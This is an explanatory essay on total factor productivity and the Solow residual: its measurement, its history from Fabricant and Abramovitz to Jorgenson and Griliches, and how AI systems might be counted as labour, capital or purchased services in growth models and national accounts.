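# Advanced AI and total factor productivity growth in economic growth models

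## How economists measure productivity growth as a residual

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from each unit of labour and capital combined. Output can grow because people work more hours or have more machines and buildings to work with. It can also grow because the same hours and the same capital yield more than they used to, and that part is TFP growth. Statisticians cannot observe TFP growth directly, so they measure output, hours and capital, work out how much growth the extra hours and capital account for, and call the remainder TFP growth, or the residual.

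In most growth models, only the residual, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), can keep raising living standards, because adding more machines eventually brings diminishing returns. The residual is also the subject of economists' biggest disagreement about artificial intelligence. In some models, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while in others the growth rate itself rises without limit.

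### The growth accounting equation

The starting point is a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output after adjusting for inflation, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is hours of work. A is the level of TFP. If A rises by 1% while K and L stay put, output rises by 1%. Over a short interval, the growth of output then splits into three pieces:

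ΔY/Y = ΔA/A + a · ΔK/K + b · ΔL/L

Here ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output, meaning the change in output as a fraction of output, and likewise for the other ratios. The elasticity of output with respect to capital, a, is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, and b is the same measure for labour. Measuring either directly would take an experiment on a whole economy, so economists use factor shares instead, which are the fractions of income that go to capital and to labour.

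Two assumptions justify the substitution, one of which is competition. A firm that takes the wage as given keeps hiring while an extra hour of work brings in more than it costs, so it stops when the extra output from one more hour (the marginal product of labour) equals the real wage, w. Since b is the marginal product of labour multiplied by L/Y, it equals wL/Y, which is labour's share of income. By the same argument, a equals rK/Y, capital's share, where r is the yearly cost of renting a unit of capital.

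The other assumption is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. It makes a and b add up to one, so that income at these rates of pay uses up the whole of output. This is handy in practice. Most firms own their capital and pay no visible rent on it, but if the shares add to one, capital's share is simply whatever labour does not get. Writing α for capital's share, the growth accounting equation is:

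ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − α · ΔK/K − (1 − α) · ΔL/L

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, with shares of 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour. Capital accounts for 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points of the growth and labour for 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. That leaves 3 − 1.4 − 0.65 = 0.95 points, so TFP grows by 0.95%.

The size of the residual depends on the assumptions of perfect competition and constant returns to scale. If firms have market power, some of the income attributed to capital is monopoly profit, so capital's share of income overstates its elasticity. If the true elasticity in the example is 0.25, the residual is 1.25%, about a third higher, with no change in any measured quantity. If there are increasing returns, an economy gets extra output merely from being bigger, and the equation includes that output in the residual too.

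The equation is also exact only for small changes. The shares change over decades, so a fixed set of weights can give misleading results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official American figures in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), therefore recomputes the weights every year, averaging each input's share of total cost with its share the year before.

### Output per hour, levels and growth rates

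News reports about productivity usually mean labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the accounting equation, and moving terms around, shows how it relates to TFP:

ΔY/Y − ΔL/L = α · (ΔK/K − ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

The first term on the right is the contribution of capital deepening, the growth of capital per hour. In the example, output per hour grows by 2%, of which 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points come from capital deepening and 0.95 from TFP. Kendrick (1961), in *The Significance of Productivity Change*, objected to using output per hour as a measure of efficiency because it rises whenever firms substitute capital for labour. A warehouse that installs conveyor belts gets more done per hour of work, but if the belts cost as much as the labour they save, the warehouse is no more efficient than before and its TFP is unchanged.

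Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.1% a year from 1987 to 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to capital deepening and 0.3 to a shift in the workforce towards better-paid age and education groups. The remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth.

Splitting growth this way can hide what caused it. A rise in TFP makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them, and the equation attributes the resulting output to capital. In the standard textbook model, where people save a constant fraction of income and capital's share is 0.35, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by about 1.5%. About a third of that gain is counted as capital deepening, although none of it would have happened without the rise in TFP.

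A higher level of TFP is also easy to confuse with faster TFP growth. If a technology makes every firm 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread, TFP grows about one percentage point a year faster during those ten years. Growth then returns to its old rate, and TFP stays 10% higher than it would have been without the technology. A change that permanently adds one percentage point to annual TFP growth also raises TFP by about 10% after ten years, but the gain reaches about 64% after fifty years, and after a century TFP is about 2.7 times what it would have been.

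The residual in year eight cannot distinguish these two cases. So without further argument, a forecast that a technology will add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade is a forecast of a one-time gain of about 5% in the level of productivity. To produce a lasting change in growth, a model needs a mechanism that keeps generating new gains after the first ones have spread.

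### The same number from wages and returns

Every unit of output is also somebody's income, so the residual can be calculated from prices without measuring a single quantity of output or input. If payments to labour and capital use up output (Y = wL + rK), then the growth of TFP equals the share-weighted growth of what the inputs earn:

ΔA/A = α · Δr/r + (1 − α) · Δw/w

Both r and w are real values, divided by the price of output. If the shares in the worked example stay constant, the real wage must grow by 2% (output growth minus hours growth) and the real return on a unit of capital must fall by 1%. The formula gives 0.35 × (−1) + 0.65 × 2 = 0.95, the same answer as before. As Kendrick explained, when productivity rises, the prices of final goods rise more slowly than the prices of the labour and capital that make them, and this is how the gains reach the people who supply those inputs.

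Large productivity gains have to appear in somebody's rate of pay or return, so factor prices are a useful check on any claim about them. Factor prices also show that TFP growth need not reach everyone equally. Fabricant (1954), in *Economic Progress and Economic Change*, found that real income per hour of work in the United States had risen faster than total productivity over eighty years, because capital had become far more plentiful relative to labour, which pushed up wages relative to the price of capital.

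### The first estimates

The idea of the residual predates the theory behind it. Griliches (1996), in *The Discovery of the Residual*, traced it to the economist Morris Copeland in 1937, and several people tried versions of the calculation over the next fifteen years. Economists took notice in the 1950s, when estimates came from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute that had spent decades assembling American income statistics.

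Solomon Fabricant, director of research at the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared the years 1869–73 with 1949–53. Real national income per head more than quadrupled, growing by 1.9% a year. Capital per head grew at about the same pace, but hours of work per head hardly changed. Based on the two inputs' market values, labour was given about three times the weight of capital. Combined input per head therefore rose by a fifth at most, and output per unit of input grew by 1.7% a year.

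Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, did a similar calculation using averages for the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53 to smooth out booms and slumps. Net product per head again roughly quadrupled. A larger share of the population worked, but the working week shrank by about a quarter, so hours worked per head fell by 6%. Capital per head tripled. With labor and capital weighted three to one, combined input per head rose by only 14%. Output per hour rose by a factor of 4.26 and output per unit of combined input by a factor of 3.48, so the residual accounts for about 86% of the growth in output per hour (comparing compound growth rates).

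Abramovitz took the weights from incomes in the 1920s, and checked how the results would change with weights from the 1870s. Capital was more expensive relative to labour in the 1870s, so the older weights count this fast-growing input more heavily. With them, the rise in combined input per head went from 14% to 44%, and the rise in productivity fell from about 250% to 175%. The choice of weights therefore makes a large difference, and no choice is uniquely right. Abramovitz argued that this comparison overstated the problem, because a consistent calculation would also revalue output at 1870s prices. Even with the 1870s weights, productivity accounts for most of the growth in product per head.

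John Kendrick's *Productivity Trends* (1956) was the broadest of these efforts. It covered the private domestic economy from 1899 to 1953, with separate estimates for 33 groups of industries. Kendrick gave more weight to hours worked in industries with higher hourly earnings, so a worker who moved to a better-paid industry added to measured labour input. He also compared only years of high activity, so that factories left idle in a slump would not be mistaken for a loss of efficiency. Output per unit of labour grew by 1.9% a year and output per unit of combined input by 1.7%. Kendrick's 1961 book again found that output per unit of combined input grew by 1.7% a year, this time for 1889 to 1957, with faster growth of 2.1% from around the First World War.

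The agreement between these studies is less impressive than it looks because they used overlapping data. Abramovitz drew on unpublished figures from Kendrick and from Simon Kuznets, the Bureau's authority on national income. Fabricant also relied on Kuznets, and Kendrick used Kuznets's estimates of consumption and investment in his output series for the years before 1929. An error in the early output statistics would therefore have affected all three studies.

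Many economists call the residual the Solow residual, after Robert Solow's 1957 paper *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. The paper covered the private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour about doubled. Solow estimated that TFP rose by about 80% in those years. Without that rise, output per hour would have grown only about an eighth as much, so he attributed one-eighth of the increase to capital and the rest to what he called technical change.

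| Study | Period | Residual's share of growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricant | 1869–73 to 1949–53 | about 90% |
| Abramovitz | 1869–78 to 1944–53 | 86% |
| Kendrick, 1956 paper | 1899–1953 | 89% |
| Kendrick, 1961 book | 1869–1953 | 80% |
| Kendrick, 1961 book | 1909–48 | 88.5% |
| Solow | 1909–49 | 87.5% |

The figures for Kendrick's book come from *Solow and Growth Accounting* (Crafts 2008), a history of the method. Crafts stresses that Solow's finding was not new. Solow's paper cited both Fabricant and Abramovitz, and added a theoretical reason to trust the calculation. The earlier studies divided an index of output by an index of inputs. They weighted inputs by their incomes because that seemed sensible, and Abramovitz wrote that his result held "if we may equate productivity with earnings". Solow began from the production function, in which output per hour can rise in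 two ways. An economy can move along the function, using more capital per hour with the same methods, or the whole function can shift, so that any given combination of capital and labour yields more. Under competition and constant returns, factor shares give the slope of the function. Economists can then use data on shares and capital to calculate how much output per hour should have risen from the movement along the function, and attribute the rest to the shift.

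This made the assumptions explicit and open to dispute. Crafts quotes Griliches as saying that it also "brought the subject from the periphery of the field to the center". Solow's label was less clearly helpful. He used "technical change" for any shift in the production function, whatever its cause, but the phrase can make readers think of inventions. Abramovitz had been more cautious and called the same quantity a measure of ignorance.

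The residual's share of growth is not always as high as seven-eighths. In the long-run estimates that Crafts assembled, the residual accounts for at most half of the growth in American output per hour before 1890 and again after 1966, even when it includes the contribution of education. The nineteenth-century figure is also uncertain. The conventional calculation puts TFP growth at 0.24% a year between 1835 and 1890, assuming that firms could substitute capital for labour fairly easily. If they could not, and if the inventions of the time favoured the use of more capital, as some historians believe, Crafts calculates from the same records of output, capital and hours that the rate was about 0.9%.

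### The long American average

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an official TFP series for the period since the Second World War. Its *Private Business Sector* (2025) index rose from 46.5 in 1950 to 106.0 in 2023, or 1.1% a year. Starting from 1948 gives 1.2%, because TFP rose by 7% in 1950 alone. These rates are not strictly comparable with the 1.7% of the early studies, because the Bureau now counts a better-educated workforce as more labour input, which removes the effect of education from the residual.

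TFP growth in private business has varied widely around its long-run average of 1.1% a year. It was 2.1% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 0.4% from 1973 to 1995. It rose to 1.6% a year over the following decade, when firms were adopting computers and the internet, and was about 0.5% from 2005 to 2019. At the long-run average rate, TFP doubles in a little over sixty years, and a technology that caused a one-time 1% increase in its level would be equal to about eleven months of growth.

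## Why the residual is called a measure of ignorance

Abramovitz meant the phrase fairly literally. In his 1956 figures, productivity accounted for almost all of the growth in American output per head. He found this "sobering, if not discouraging", because economists knew little about why productivity rises. He therefore called its apparent importance "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth", and he also took it as a sign of where economists should look next.

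Abramovitz believed that inputs mattered more than his figures implied. Hours per head had barely changed, but total hours had tripled since the 1870s and total capital had grown almost tenfold. If a larger economy can divide its work more finely, some of the rise in productivity came from having more inputs. His input measures were also too narrow. They did not account for the workforce's falling share of teenagers and old men, whose output was relatively low. They also left out spending on health, schooling and research, which raises future output much as a new machine does. Even with these corrections, he expected "a huge area" of growth to remain that only higher productivity could explain.

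### One number, many causes

Nobody can read a cause off the residual, because it comes from a subtraction. Let e_Y, e_K and e_L be the errors in the measured growth of output, capital and hours (measured growth minus true growth). The factor shares, α and 1 − α, may also differ from the true elasticities, a and b. Putting all this into the growth accounting equation gives:

measured residual = ΔA/A + e_Y − α · e_K − (1 − α) · e_L + (a − α) · ΔK/K + (b − (1 − α)) · ΔL/L

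Statisticians see only the residual, which combines TFP growth with measurement error. A residual of 1% could mean that TFP grew by 1%, or that it did not grow and measured output growth is one percentage point too high.

Even true TFP growth, the first term on the right, has several sources. New technology is the obvious one. In nineteenth-century America, the telegraph let railways carry the same traffic on single tracks instead of double ones, which took less capital. *The Search for the Sources of Growth* (Abramovitz, 1993) takes this example from the economic historian Alex Field. Better organisation can also raise TFP, without any invention. A hospital that reschedules its operating theatres may treat more patients with the same surgeons and rooms.

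TFP also rises when an economy corrects a misallocation of resources. For example, an economy might have 50 farm workers who each produce 10 units and 50 factory workers who each produce 20. If ten farm workers move to factories, and output per worker stays the same in both places, total output rises from 1,500 to 1,600 units. With no change in total hours or capital, the residual is almost 7%, although no farm or factory has become more productive.

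The residual also includes economies of scale. In *Total Factor Productivity*, Hulten (2001) reports a study by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri of the American electrical machinery industry, where TFP grew 1.99% a year between 1960 and 1980. They attributed only 35% of this growth to technical innovation, though one would expect technology to dominate in such an industry. They attributed another 42% to economies of scale and 21% to the costs of adjusting inputs, which left 2% unexplained.

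The remaining terms in the equation are unrelated to efficiency. Market power, which distorts the weights, can raise the residual as well as lower it. Suppose the true elasticities are 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, and firms charge 25% more than their marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Labour's share of income is then 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If hours grow by 5% and capital stays constant, output grows by 3.75%, but the accounting formula attributes only 3 points of that to labour. The other 0.75 points go into the residual. Hulten credits the economist Robert Hall with showing this bias and sees no way to avoid it within the method, because the method uses prices in place of marginal products.

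Idle capacity causes an error in measured capital. Suppose a factory cuts its working week by 10%, and hours worked, machine time and output all fall by 10%. Statisticians record the fall in hours but count the same machines as before. With a capital share of 0.35, the residual is −10 + 0.65 × 10 = −3.5%, so the factory appears to have become less efficient.

Unmeasured quality can distort measures of both output and capital. Until 1986 the American national accounts treated computer prices as constant, so a machine with twice the power at the same price counted as the same amount of computer. The new price index adjusted for quality and fell by 15% a year or more. *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (Griliches, 1994) attributes about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s to this correction. Because statisticians did not make the same correction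 for semiconductors, which computer makers buy, it also led them to overstate productivity growth in the computer industry.

Some inputs are not measured at all. Training staff builds intangible capital, but if a company's accountants record it as an ordinary expense, the extra output in later years has no measured input to explain it and ends up in the residual. AI services raise a similar question of what to count as an input. Natural resources can push the residual down. As miners use up the best ore, each tonne takes more labour and equipment, so measured TFP can fall even while mining methods improve.

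Finally, the residual includes measurement error. Griliches (2001), in *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth*, suspected that statisticians were still counting much of the equipment in factories that companies had closed. During a wave of closures, this would overstate capital growth and so understate TFP growth.

### Attempts to shrink it

If the residual is a mixture, economists can try to remove some of its components. Edward Denison, an American economist, did this in a series of books published between 1962 and 1985. He started with a crude residual similar to other economists'. According to Abramovitz, it made up 83% of the growth in labour productivity between 1929 and 1982.

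Denison then estimated how much growth came from education and other changes in the workforce, people leaving farms and small businesses for better-paid jobs, and the economy's growing scale. He estimated education's contribution from the earnings of workers with different amounts of schooling. He reduced the earnings differences by about 40% because people who stay longer at school also tend to differ in ability. A group that earned 50% more than another therefore counted as 30% more labour per hour. Education explained 27% of the growth in output per worker. After all the adjustments, the residual had fallen to 44% of labour productivity growth, and Denison called it the advance of knowledge "not elsewhere classified". Parts of the breakdown rest on judgement, and Hulten describes Denison's explanations of the residual as informed guesses and assumptions.

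Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, were more ambitious. Their hypothesis was that with accurate measures of inputs and outputs the residual would almost vanish. They took the American private economy from 1945 to 1965 and made one correction after another:

| Correction, added to those above it | TFP growth, % a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
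|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52.4% |
| Goods and inputs combined with changing weights | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| Prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| Intensity of use of machines and labour | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| Capital weighted by its yearly cost | 0.58 | 82.7% |
| Labour weighted by schooling | 0.10 | 96.7% |

The correction to investment prices was needed because the official price index for most buildings tracked the cost of construction workers and materials, and ignored gains in how efficiently builders used them. In highway construction, input costs rose by about 67% between 1947 and 1959, while the price of finished highways rose by about 22%. An index that overstates price increases understates real investment, and therefore the growth of both output and capital. The error in capital mattered more, because capital's share of income was larger than investment's share of output.

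Jorgenson and Griliches used data on electric motors in manufacturing to measure how intensively firms used their machines, and assumed that the rest of the economy followed the same trend. They also weighted each type of capital by what it would cost to rent for a year. Trucks wear out sooner than offices of the same value and must earn more each year to cover their cost, so a shift from buildings towards equipment counts as an increase in capital input. For labour, they weighted men's hours by the relative pay of each schooling group.

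They did not conclude that knowledge was unimportant. They thought it accumulates like other capital, through spending that has to earn a return, so the inputs already included most of its contribution.

Fabricant remarked that measured ignorance rose and fell with the method. Here, TFP growth over the same twenty years was 1.60% or 0.10%, depending on the extent of the corrections. The choice of years also mattered. When the period began in 1953 instead of 1945, the full set of corrections cut TFP growth from 2.12% to 0.72%, still well above zero.

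*Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969) examined why Denison's own estimate for 1950 to 1962, 1.37 percentage points a year, was so much higher than his opponents'. Denison objected to their starting in 1945, because the end of wartime production and price controls distorted the output figures for the next few years. Starting in 1948 raised the corrected figure from 0.10 to 0.74, but the corrected data for 1950 to 1962 gave only 0.30, so the starting year did not explain the gap. Denison had also measured the whole economy's output after subtracting depreciation, while his opponents measured private output before depreciation. Converting his estimate to their definitions changed it only to 1.38, so definitions did not explain the gap either.

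The largest cause was the adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines. It implied that machines ran for more and more hours, even between comparable points in the business cycle. A few figures on electric motors are weak evidence for such a trend across an entire economy. Jorgenson and Griliches had themselves called their reliance on long-term trends in utilisation the most serious weakness of the study.

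The American government's statisticians published the exchange in full in 1972. Ramey (2021) writes in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* that by then Jorgenson and Griliches had revised their estimates towards Denison's and gave productivity a much larger role, although the two sides still disagreed about capital. Griliches later wrote that Denison had corrected "some of our overreaching". He also noted with regret that by the end of the century the original claim had more or less come true, since inputs accounted for nearly all measured growth. But this was because productivity growth had slowed, which shrank the unexplained part of growth without making the explained part any bigger.

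### Why a smaller residual may not mean more knowledge

In 1993, Abramovitz argued that even his original residual, which left 90% of the growth in output per head unexplained, was only "a lower-bound measure of our ignorance". He thought economists did not really understand the other 10% either. Growth accounting adds up the contributions of capital, education and so on as if each would have been the same without the others, but they affect one another.

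His main example was the nineteenth century. Between 1855 and 1890, American output per hour grew by 1.06% a year, of which capital deepening accounts for 0.70 points and TFP for 0.36. The TFP figure understates the role of technology in the age of railways and steam, because the new methods of the time needed a great deal of capital. By 1890 the railways had absorbed more investment in structures and equipment than all other non-agricultural industry.

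The evidence for this interpretation comes from income shares. Capital grew faster than labour through most of the century, and estimates of how easily firms could substitute one for the other imply that capital's share of income should have fallen if technology favoured neither, but it rose by 41%. Abramovitz calls this a presumption rather than proof because the early data are poor. If he is right, growth accounting counts much of technology's contribution as capital's, and a more careful measure of capital would have made that contribution even harder to see.

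He made a similar argument about schooling in the twentieth century. Families bore heavy costs to keep their children in school, which he attributed largely to new technology raising the pay of educated workers. Capital investment can also affect productivity. When firms invest faster, their machines are newer on average and they adopt new methods sooner, so a burst of investment temporarily raises measured TFP growth.

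### Technology or arithmetic

Many economists nevertheless treat the residual as a measure of technology. Baily (2023) notes that it is "often associated with technical change". In a history of the idea, Ibanca Anand suggests that economists adopted names such as total factor productivity partly to avoid embarrassment over a large unexplained number. Griliches thought the renaming had turned a gap in economists' understanding into an intellectual asset, perhaps by accident.

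The longer the period, the more of the residual is likely to be technology in a broad sense. Idle capacity rises and falls with the business cycle, while the movement of workers out of farming, the increase in years of schooling and the widening of profit margins cannot continue indefinitely. Of these factors, only useful knowledge could plausibly keep TFP rising for 150 years.

This does not make the two equal, even in the long run. Researchers' wages and equipment already count as inputs. Hulten explains that if research earned society only an ordinary return, it would add nothing to the residual, however many inventions it produced. The residual includes only the part of research's benefit that nobody paid for.

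The residual also depends on income shares. If technology makes every hour of labour 2% more effective each year and does nothing for capital, TFP grows by 2% times labour's share of income. That is 1.3% if the share is 0.65 and 1.1% if it is 0.55, even though the pace of invention is the same.

A very different reading holds that the residual is bookkeeping. National accountants treat profit as whatever income is left after wages, so Y = wL + rK is true of any economy, however it makes things. Suppose the shares stay constant. Writing the identity in growth rates and adding up over time then gives:

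Y = c · r^α · w^(1 − α) · K^α · L^(1 − α)

where c is a constant. This has the form of a standard production function, with c · r^α · w^(1 − α) in the place of A. But the derivation assumed nothing about technology or competition. An economy of monopolists, or one in which no two firms used similar methods, would fit the formula perfectly. So a good fit is no evidence that the production function exists, and what economists call TFP growth may be only the average growth of real wages and profit rates under another name.

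Leading growth accountants concede a good part of this. Jorgenson has called the idea of a production function for the whole economy "highly problematical", because every sector's technology would have to contain a replica of it. Hulten points out that if such a function does not exist, the residual loses its unique link to efficiency. The index can even depend on the path an economy takes, so an index that began at 100 could end at a different value even if output and inputs returned to their starting levels.

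The reply to the bookkeeping view is that the identity balances in money, while TFP concerns quantities. Suppose output doubles while hours and machines stay the same. At the old prices, output is now worth twice as much as the inputs, and the accounts balance only if the value of the inputs is multiplied by two. That factor of two is the rise in TFP. Wages and profits also rise, but the identity does not explain why there is more income to receive.

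Jorgenson and Griliches made a similar point in defence of their own method. Denison had observed that advances in knowledge disappear as a source of growth if a rise in an input's marginal product counts as more of that input. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that this misread their hypothesis because they kept an input's price separate from its quantity, so their residual did not have to be zero. For example, a welder who earns twice as much per hour because of a better torch still supplies the same number of hours.

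The residual measures how much more output an economy gets from the inputs that statisticians have counted. Interpreting that gain as a shift in what is technically possible requires the production function and all its assumptions. Neither the residual nor the production function shows what caused the gain.

### Forecasting without a cause

Forecasters can extend a trend they do not understand, as long as its causes do not change. In the 1960s it seemed safe to assume they would not. Griliches recalls that economists had settled on education, science and industrial research as the explanation for growth, and hoped that recent rates of technical change would continue.

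Someone in 1973 who extrapolated the postwar growth rate of American TFP, 2.1% a year, would have predicted a 58% gain by 1995. The actual gain was about 9%.

Economists could neither predict the productivity slowdown nor explain it afterwards with any confidence, which suggests that they did not know what had driven the earlier growth. Productivity growth did not recover when energy became cheap again, which counts against the obvious explanation, the jump in oil prices. Weaker research spending does not fit well either, because TFP growth fell by more in Japan and France, where there was no such decline in research. Griliches eventually wondered whether the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s had all been real. Statisticians have never known how to measure productivity in many services, yet their figures showed service productivity growing before the slowdown and hardly growing after it.

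A forecast that TFP will keep growing at its historical average therefore assumes that new sources of growth will replace those that run out, such as the movement of workers out of farming, at about the same rate as in the past. AI could change that rate, but the old trend can't be used to estimate by how much. An estimate has to come from a model of how AI affects production or research.

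## Whether AI workers count as an input or appear in the residual

Suppose AI systems take on cognitive work across an economy, such as answering customers, checking contracts and writing software. Output rises by 6%. The computing equipment that runs the systems costs 2% of output a year, and nothing else changes. What statisticians count as an input determines how much of the 6% is TFP growth.

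Statisticians could treat the AI systems as extra workers and value their work at all the output it adds. With labour's share of income at 65%, people would have to work about 9.2% more hours to produce another 6% of output, so the statisticians would add 9.2% to labour input. That accounts for 0.65 × 9.2 ≈ 6 points of growth and leaves a residual of 0. If they instead count the computing equipment as capital and value its services at their yearly cost, capital accounts for 2 points and the residual is 4. If they don't count the AI at all, the whole 6% is TFP growth.

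| What statisticians count | Growth explained by inputs | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| AI work as labour, at its full value | 6 points | 0 |
| Computing equipment as capital, at cost | 2 points | 4 |
| Neither | 0 points | 6 |

Every row describes the same economy. The figure of 4 is closest to the usual meaning of TFP growth, because it compares the extra output with the resources the economy gave up to get it. AI work can be worth more in total than it costs because firms buy it until the last unit is worth only its price, and the earlier units are worth more.

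Economists who build growth models have counted AI both as labour and as capital. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, adds AI agents to the labour input:

Y = K^α · [A · (L_H + ω · L_AI)]^(1 − α)

Here L_H is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, which Sytsma varies between 1 and 10. If labour's share is 65%, agents doing the work of 9.2% more workers would raise output by about 6% without any change in A. But the number of agents in this model is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, which official statisticians would count as capital. Sytsma notes that a similar model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also counts the machines as capital.

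Forecasts of TFP growth from different models are therefore not always comparable, even when they describe the same future. Forecasts of GDP growth are easier to compare, but they don't isolate TFP growth. In Sytsma's simulations, GDP grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster if AI can replace workers than if it remains a tool. That figure includes both the AI agents' own work in production and the faster TFP growth from their research.

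### How national accountants record AI

Official labour input consists of hours worked by people, so AI enters the statistics as capital, as a purchased service or not at all. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the American accounts have no separate entry for AI. Spending on it falls into wider categories such as computers, software and research.

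Data centres count as investment, including their buildings, servers and AI chips. This investment adds to output in the year a company makes it, and the data centre then adds to capital input for as long as it runs. Imported hardware also joins the capital stock, but buying it doesn't raise GDP, because accountants subtract imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculated that investment in computers and software added more than one percentage point to annualised American GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Until imported servers do useful work, they raise measured inputs without raising output, which lowers the residual.

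Even the yearly cost of a server, which the thought experiment took as given, is hard to measure. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including land, buildings and cooling. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, though running it costs only about $0.2 million. If the rack lasts five years and investors require a return of 8%, owning it costs about $1.3 million a year. The standard method assigns capital all the income that labour does not receive, so it would use something close to the rental income, which is at least five times as high. Large customers negotiate discounts and not every rack is always in use, but the weight on AI hardware could still vary several-fold depending on which measure is used.

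Software and research also count as investment. When OpenAI rents computers to train a new model, the cost enters GDP as research spending and the trained model becomes an asset. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, groups AI with software and recognises data as an asset. The Digitalization Task Team's *Results of the global consultation on guidance note DZ.7*, which put forward the new treatment of AI, proposed excluding the cost of training data from the value of AI and recording it as a data asset or a running cost instead.

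Firms produce most of their data assets themselves, and accountants value these assets at what they cost to make, which can hide productivity gains. If AI lets a company assemble the same database for half the cost, the database's recorded value also halves, and the company appears to have produced less. Only a price index that falls by half would correct the error. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) describe a similar problem in public services, where statisticians often measure output by the cost of inputs, so a school that teaches better with the same budget shows no gain.

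How the accounts treat AI that firms buy from others depends on the contract. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new rulebook, classes most cloud computing as an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in production, like electricity. It classes software licences as assets if they last more than a year, or if they last one year and renew automatically. If two firms use the same AI system in the same way but under different contracts, the accounts can therefore record more capital at one and higher running costs at the other.

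Renting AI instead of owning the equipment need not change the national residual. Suppose the firms in the thought experiment rent all their AI from a domestic provider. Their sales rise by 6 and their AI bills by 2, so their contribution to GDP rises by 4 with no extra labour or capital. The provider's contribution rises by 2, and its computing equipment accounts for all of that increase. The national residual is 4, the same as if the firms had owned the equipment. It is also 4 if the provider is foreign. GDP then rises by only 4 because accountants subtract the imported service, but the country has no extra capital to explain any of that rise.

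Free services are harder to account for. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service among an estimated 400 million weekly users, or about 4%. If employees use a free chatbot from a foreign company, their firm produces more with no recorded input, and the residual is 6. A free AI model that runs on computers the firm already owns has the same effect. When households use AI for free, the measured residual is too low instead. Help with planning a holiday does not count towards GDP, but the servers that provide it are part of capital input. If all the AI work in the thought experiment were free help for households from a domestic provider, measured output would not rise, and the residual would be −2.

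To turn spending into quantities, statisticians also need price indexes that adjust for quality. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give the example of Microsoft's office software. A personal subscription had cost $70 a year since 2017, and in January 2025 Microsoft began offering AI features for another $30. Real output per subscription rises by 43% if statisticians treat the extra $30 as payment for a better product, but does not change if they treat it as a price rise.

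Quality adjustment can also move productivity growth from one industry to another. In 2023 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services, starting with data for 2016. Since firms buy these services as intermediate inputs, total GDP did not change, but its division between industries did. When an index shows computing getting cheaper, its sellers appear to produce more and their customers appear to use more. Measured TFP therefore rises among the sellers and falls among the customers.

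Many of AI's effects involve no new product or purchase that statisticians could identify. Coyle and Poquiz mention Qantas, an airline that saves fuel by planning flight routes with AI, and retailers that use AI to predict what customers will buy. Savings like these normally appear as TFP growth. But AI can also remove the need for a service people used to pay for. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a cough needs no treatment, the patient is as well off as after a visit to the doctor, but GDP is lower by the price of the visit.

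### AI in the production of software and other knowledge

AI can be both an input and a source of TFP growth if it improves how capital goods are made. Bontadini and colleagues divide the economy into two sectors. An upstream sector produces intangible capital, which is capital without physical form, such as software, research, designs and marketing. This sector includes such work done inside ordinary companies, for example by a carmaker's design department. A downstream sector uses the intangible capital, together with labour and machines, to produce everything else.

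AI raises TFP upstream, so the same programmers and computers produce more software. Bontadini and colleagues call this the production effect. As software and other intangibles become cheaper relative to other goods, firms use more of them per hour of work. This is capital deepening, and they call it the use effect. In the long run, the two effects add up to:

extra growth in output per hour = u · d + u · d / (1 − α)

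Here u is the upstream sector's share of output, which the calculation assumes equals intangible capital's share of income; d is the number of percentage points by which upstream TFP growth exceeds TFP growth in the rest of the economy; and 1 − α is labour's share of income. For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues use u = 15%, d = 2.5 points and a labour share of 60%. The production effect is 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 points a year and the use effect is 0.375/0.6 = 0.625 points, for a total of 1 point. For Europe they assume u = 10% and d = 1 point, and get about 0.3 points.

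These are estimates of labour productivity growth. In the American case, only the production effect of 0.375 points is TFP growth. The figures also describe a long-run state, and the model does not specify how long the economy takes to reach it.

The estimate is large partly because software and other intangibles already make up a large share of the economy. Bontadini and colleagues contrast this with steam power between 1760 and 1800. TFP in the steam industry grew by about 3% a year, but the industry made up only 0.2% of the economy. Steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, including the contribution from steam engines used elsewhere in the economy.

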